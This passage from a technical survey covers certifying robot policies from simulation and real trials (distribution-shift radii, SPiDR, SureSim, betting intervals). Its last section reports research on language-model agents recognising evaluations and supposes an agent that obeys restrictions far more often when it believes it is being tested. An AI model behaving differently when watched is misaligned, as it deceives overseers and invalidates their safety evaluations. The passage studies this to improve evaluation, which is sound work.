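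In a sequence-design task, more than 80% of an uncontrolled policy's proposals became infeasible. The method controlled this share, and moderate limits even improved the best designs. The tests did not include robot control, where the ratios of successive actions multiply, so a limit of 1.1 on each action allows a ratio of nearly 14,000 over 100 steps.

### Where the radius comes from

Every bound for an unknown Q needs a radius, which cannot be calculated from samples from P. The robot's training floors are the same whether it will work in the office or in the garage, so any rule that uses only those floors gives the same radius for both, although the distances are 0.05 and 0.35.

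Suppose the engineer classifies 500 floors from the deployment site into the four types. A standard bound then gives the site's true frequencies to within a total variation distance of about 0.09, with 99% confidence. But if the engineer can run the robot on those 500 floors, the lowest result certifies the policy for the site directly, with a risk below 1%. Estimating the distance is worthwhile mainly when measuring a floor is much cheaper or safer than testing the robot on it, or when many policies will use the same estimate.

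Weber and colleagues point out that any continuous distribution has a Hellinger distance of 1 from a finite sample, so comparing raw samples is useless. Grouping the values into intervals solves this, but it can hide differences within an interval and so underestimate the distance. Rahaman and colleagues use a few deployment trajectories to estimate the distance between prediction errors rather than between whole environments. For conditions without data, they pool data from the most similar known conditions, so the guarantee depends on how similar those conditions are.

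Physical limits are more useful for Wasserstein balls. A maintenance rule may ensure that tyre wear changes friction by at most 0.02, but physics rarely limits how many floors are oily, so frequencies usually have to come from records or people who know the site. Feldman and colleagues suggest monitoring during use whether new data keep looking unusual compared with the old. This can reveal that the distribution has moved, but only after the robot has encountered the change.

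Rahaman and colleagues write that the radius r cannot be known without prior knowledge, and that engineers could treat it as an adjustable setting. One objection is that choosing a radius only replaces uncertainty about whether the policy works under Q with uncertainty about whether Q lies within that radius, which the 99% confidence does not cover. An engineer who sees the bounds first can also pick the largest radius that still gives an acceptable result.

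The objection is correct about the guarantee as a whole, but the new question can be easier to investigate. Instead of choosing a radius, the engineer can calculate how large a shift the certificate tolerates. If the certified risk is 2.7% and the highest acceptable risk is 10%, the limit is a total variation distance of 0.073, a Hellinger distance of 0.11 or a likelihood ratio of 3.7. Few people could judge whether a site lies within a Hellinger distance of 0.11, but a site manager may well know whether any kind of floor is more than 3.7 times as common there as in the tests. The likelihood-ratio limit applies to every kind of floor, however, including those too rare to have appeared in the tests.

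## Certified performance against measured real-world performance

Most of the certificates so far concern simulated environments, and researchers checked most of them with further simulations. The few tests on real machines show that a policy can meet a limit in simulation and break it on hardware. Chance accounts for some disagreements, because a certificate may be false with probability η and a handful of real trials can mislead. Most of the others have one of four causes:

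- The simulator leaves out an effect. A car simulator without tyre forces cannot reproduce a skid at any parameter setting.
- The test environments come from the wrong distribution, as when the parcel robot moves from its test floors to the garage.
- The algorithm uses a proxy for a quantity in the theorem, usually because measuring that quantity would require the real system.
- The success measure omits something important. For example, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use data from a standard test in which a robot arm lines up with a reflective target instead of inserting a peg into a hole. A certificate for this test does not cover a peg that jams.

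### SPiDR's bound on real costs

*SPiDR* combines a theorem about real costs with tests on two robots. The method trains a policy to maximise reward while keeping its expected discounted cost within a budget d. For a walking robot, the cost could be 1 for every step in which a joint comes too close to its limit. The theorem starts from this bound:

C_real(π) ≤ average C_sim(π) + (γL / (1 − γ)) · average D(s, a)

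D(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the simulators and over the states and actions the policy visits in them. L limits how fast the expected future cost changes with the state. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, an average distance of 0.01 per step can add 0.99 to the cost. Unlike Chen and colleagues' bound on the sim-to-real gap, this bound does not require the real system to be one of the simulators.

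Suppose that training charges the policy γL/(1 − γ) times the largest D of any simulator at each state and action. If the total cost in simulation then stays within d, so does the real cost. But D depends on the real dynamics, which are unknown before deployment. The algorithm therefore replaces it with the disagreement among randomised simulators:

1. Draw simulators from P and run the current policy in each.
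2. At every step, give the same state and action to n more simulators drawn from P, and record the next state that each one produces.
3. Compute v(s, a), the variance of these next states, summed over the components of the state.
4. Add λ·v(s, a) to the cost of that step, where λ is a constant chosen by the engineer.
5. Update the policy to raise its reward while keeping the penalised cost within d.

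In three simulated tasks, n = 8 was enough to keep the cost within budget, and values up to 32 barely slowed training.

### Simulators that share an error

A second theorem connects the proxy to the real discrepancy. It assumes that the real system and every simulator lie within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of the average over all simulators. It also assumes a bounded set of states and a minimum spread in the predictions. With high probability, the largest D is then at most

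C₁·v(s, a) + C₂·ε + terms that shrink as n grows

Adding more simulators does not remove the C₂·ε term. The minimum spread gives v a positive lower bound, so a large enough λ can cover this term as well. But the necessary λ depends on ε, the distance between the real system and the simulators, which simulation alone cannot measure.

The assumptions also fit many robot simulators poorly. The constants in the shrinking terms grow with the number of states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions. If every simulator is deterministic and its predictions vary continuously with its parameters, each simulator's divergence from the average of the simulators is infinite.

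The proxy fails completely when all the simulators share the same error. Suppose the parcel robot's simulators vary the friction but always model the floor as level. A robot standing with its brakes off stays still in all of them, so v is zero and the penalty is zero for every λ. But the robot would roll away on a real floor with a slight slope, so every prediction is wrong.

The paper's own example, in which domain randomisation breaks a cost limit, has a similar problem. Its simulators are all identical, and v reflects only the randomness of their transitions. If the real transition probabilities differ from the simulated ones by 0.05 and γ is 0.9, λ must be exactly 1.8. If λ is smaller, the chosen policy breaks the limit in the real environment, and if it is larger, no policy meets the penalised budget.

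SPiDR can stay within its safety budget even when all its training simulators share an error. In one experiment, a simulated race car was trained with a model that ignores the forces between the tyres and the ground, then tested in a simulator that includes them. SPiDR was the only method tested that stayed within budget. Plain domain randomisation remained unsafe even when the range of the throttle parameter was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. SPiDR probably succeeded because the training simulators disagree most when the car drives fast, which is also when tyre forces matter most. Its penalty for disagreement would then discourage fast driving, even though none of those simulators includes tyre forces.

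In all six simulated tasks, the average penalty was larger than the actual difference in cost between training and test environments, though only just for a walking humanoid. This supports the proxy under the kinds of error introduced in these tests, but a real machine's errors may be different.

### Results on two robots

The researchers then tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and harder collisions added more to its cost. The Go1 had to follow speed and turning commands, and each step in which a joint entered the outermost part of its range added 1 to its cost. The researchers trained policies with five random seeds and tested each policy in five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

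Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the cost budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real robots, a car and a Go1. SPiDR's policies stayed within budget on both. They also earned more reward on the car, because the other policies drove faster and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. The difference in safety remained with another training algorithm.

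Training with a stricter budget, a simpler remedy also tested on the car, reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the limit, even with a training budget of zero. The training algorithm could not find a policy that met the zero budget, so the test does not rule out stricter budgets in general.

Another method, RAMU, estimates values pessimistically but trains in only one simulator. With RAMU's policies, the Go1 robot followed commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while it completed every trial with SPiDR's. The researchers think RAMU failed mainly because it lacked domain randomisation, so this result is not evidence against pessimistic value estimates.

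The way λ is chosen limits what the tests show about the theorem. *SPiDR* recommends starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the real cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is therefore safe only if the engineer's initial guess is large enough. The results show that suitable values exist for these two robots, but simulation alone did not identify them.

The number of trials is also small. If a policy completes all ten, its true completion rate is at least 74% with 95% confidence. The limit on joint positions is only a partial measure of safety, because a robot can keep every joint within range and still fall. The researchers chose it partly because the robot's sensors measure joints reliably.

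### Intervals from real trials alone

An engineer can also certify a policy without a simulator. The engineer runs the policy n times on the real robot, in conditions drawn independently from the deployment distribution, and scores each run between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average score lies within √(ln(2/η)/(2n)) of the observed average, with confidence 1 − η.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies report success rates from only about 20 to 40 trials. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 0.30 on the average of 20 runs at 95% confidence, and reducing that margin to 0.05 takes 738 runs. If every score is either 0 or 1, an exact binomial interval is narrower, but 14 successes in 20 runs still give an interval of 46% to 88% for the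 true success rate.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. It adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that uses a small set of accurate measurements to correct a large set of predictions. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a large number of environments, such as combinations of an object and its starting position, and build a simulated copy of each.
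2. Run the policy in every simulated copy.
3. Choose n of the environments at random and run the real robot in them too.
4. Take the average simulated score and add the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the n pairs.

Suppose the simulated scores average 0.80, and in 60 paired trials the real scores average 0.15 lower than the simulated ones. The corrected estimate is 0.65. If the simulator overstates every score by the same amount, the correction removes the error exactly.

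The difference between real and simulated scores usually varies from trial to trial, which limits the precision of an estimate that corrects the simulated average by the mean difference. If both scores have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. If ρ is below 0.5, the estimate is less precise than the average of the real scores alone, even with unlimited simulation.

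Badithela and colleagues tested the method with two policies on a robot arm that picks up toy objects. The first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations of placing a tomato on a plate. The second was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that they trained further on seven objects. The table shows the reduction in real trials compared with using real trials alone to get an interval of the same width, at 90% confidence with 60 paired trials.

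| Policy and test | Correlation of paired scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, various objects | 0.72 | Just over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | Just over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated trials reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. Real trials alone would have required about 80 objects instead of 60 to reach the same width. Each object took five runs of the robot, so the simulated trials saved roughly 100 runs.

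The last row differs from the second only in leaving out the hardest starting position. The simulator correctly predicted that this position was harder than the others, but not the smaller differences among the remaining trials. With that position left out, the interval was still valid but no narrower than without simulation. Extra simulations also stop helping once the differences between the pairs account for most of the error, which happened after about 500 simulated trials in the test with four positions.

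The theorem requires the extra simulated environments to come from the same distribution as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had only about 120 real objects, so they took the extra objects from an online collection and removed those unlike any real one. If the remaining objects were still easier to handle in simulation by 0.10 on average, the estimate would be up to 0.10 too high, and the paired trials would not reveal it.

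The score also gives partial credit. A real trial earns 0.5 for a successful grasp and 1 for completing the task, so an average of 0.5 could mean that the robot completed the task in half the trials, or that it lifted every object but never put one in the right place.

Reports of very high correlations between simulation and reality often compare average success rates across policies, whereas SureSim relies on predicting individual trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared the success rates of six policies, each run in 90 real sessions, with those from a learned video simulator and found a correlation of 0.983. A simulator can rank six policies perfectly without predicting which trials of any one policy will fail.

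Correlation is also unaffected by constant errors. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated and real scores were strongly correlated, but the simulated scores were slightly higher. Realistic images are no substitute for comparing simulated scores with real ones, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends validating simulators with paired measurements. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recommends that researchers report whether they ran paired real trials and how many.

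### Betting on real outcomes

The method of Chen and Weng uses simulators without pairing individual trials. It builds on Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, whose method estimates a robot's average performance but gives no interval. The newer method tests every possible value of the average score, μ, with an imaginary bet:

1. Start with a wealth of 1 for each candidate value μ.
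2. Before each real run, use the simulators' predictions to choose a stake b for each candidate.
3. After the run, multiply the candidate's wealth by 1 + b(y − μ), where y is the observed score.
4. Exclude any candidate whose wealth has ever reached 1/η, which is 20 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest remaining candidate.

Suppose the candidate success rate is 0.5 and the simulators predict an average score of 0.8 with a variance of 0.16. In its most aggressive setting, the method's formula gives a stake of 0.3/(0.16 + 0.3²) = 1.2. A success then multiplies the wealth by 1.6 and a failure multiplies it by 0.4. If the true success rate is 0.5, the two multipliers average to 1, so the wealth does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Seven successes in a row raise the wealth to about 27, which is above 20 and so excludes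 the candidate.

The proof in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) requires only that the method choose each stake before seeing the outcome, so the interval is valid even if the simulators are completely wrong. If they predicted 0.2 instead of 0.8, the stake would be −1.2 and each success would reduce the wealth, so excluding 0.5 would take more runs. The method gives more weight to the simulators that best predict the scores observed so far, which limits the number of extra runs if at least one simulator is accurate.

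The engineer can check the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, whereas doing this with an ordinary fixed-sample interval would make errors more likely. An earlier method by Vincent and colleagues, as described by Chen and Weng, instead certifies real performance from simulations and an assumed limit on the sim-to-real difference. If the assumed limit is too small, that certificate can be false.

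In synthetic tests and tests with data from three real robots, betting intervals were on average 51.6% ± 16% narrower than those of nine other methods. Interval width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it would otherwise take about four times as many runs. With ten runs or fewer, the advantage was only about 10%. With the worst set of simulators, it was 22.9% ± 60%, which suggests that some betting intervals were wider than the alternatives. The averages exclude SureSim, which applied to only one of the tests.

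In two of the real-robot tests, the "simulators" were simple probability distributions unrelated to the robot. This is possible because the method uses only the mean and variance of the score from each simulator. On a humanoid robot, three physics simulators worked about as well overall as sets containing many more of these distributions.

### Real trials under changed conditions

An interval from real trials applies only to the conditions those trials sample. *Mask World Model* (2026) tests a robot policy on four tasks, such as pouring water and putting a book on a shelf, with changes to the tablecloth, the brightness of the lighting or the colour of the objects. The researchers ran 20 real trials for each combination of task and change, which makes 240 trials per policy.

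The new policy succeeded in 56.3% of trials under changed lighting and 42.5% with objects of a new colour. Overall it retained 62% of its normal success rate, more than any other policy in the comparison. The researchers were testing their own method. With 80 trials per change, the uncertainty intervals are also wide, about 45% to 67% for lighting and 32% to 54% for colour. The drop is still large for changes that barely affect the physics of the task.

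Testing every combination of changes on a real robot takes too many trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore uses a statistical model to choose which camera angles, table heights and object positions to test within a budget of 100 trials. These trials are not independent draws from the deployment distribution, so the simple intervals above do not apply to their average.

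### Agents that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a policy behaves in deployment as it did in tests under the same conditions. Language-model agents may violate this assumption if they can recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing. Models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary conversations. Recognition invalidates a certificate only if the agent's behaviour depends on it. Suppose an agent obeys a restriction in 99% of the runs it believes are tests and 60% of the others. If it recognises every test, running more tests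 will only give a more precise estimate of the 99%. Any cue that identifies a test makes the test distribution differ from the deployment distribution, even if both contain the same tasks. Trials sampled from real use avoid this problem only if the agent cannot distinguish them from runs that nobody checks.
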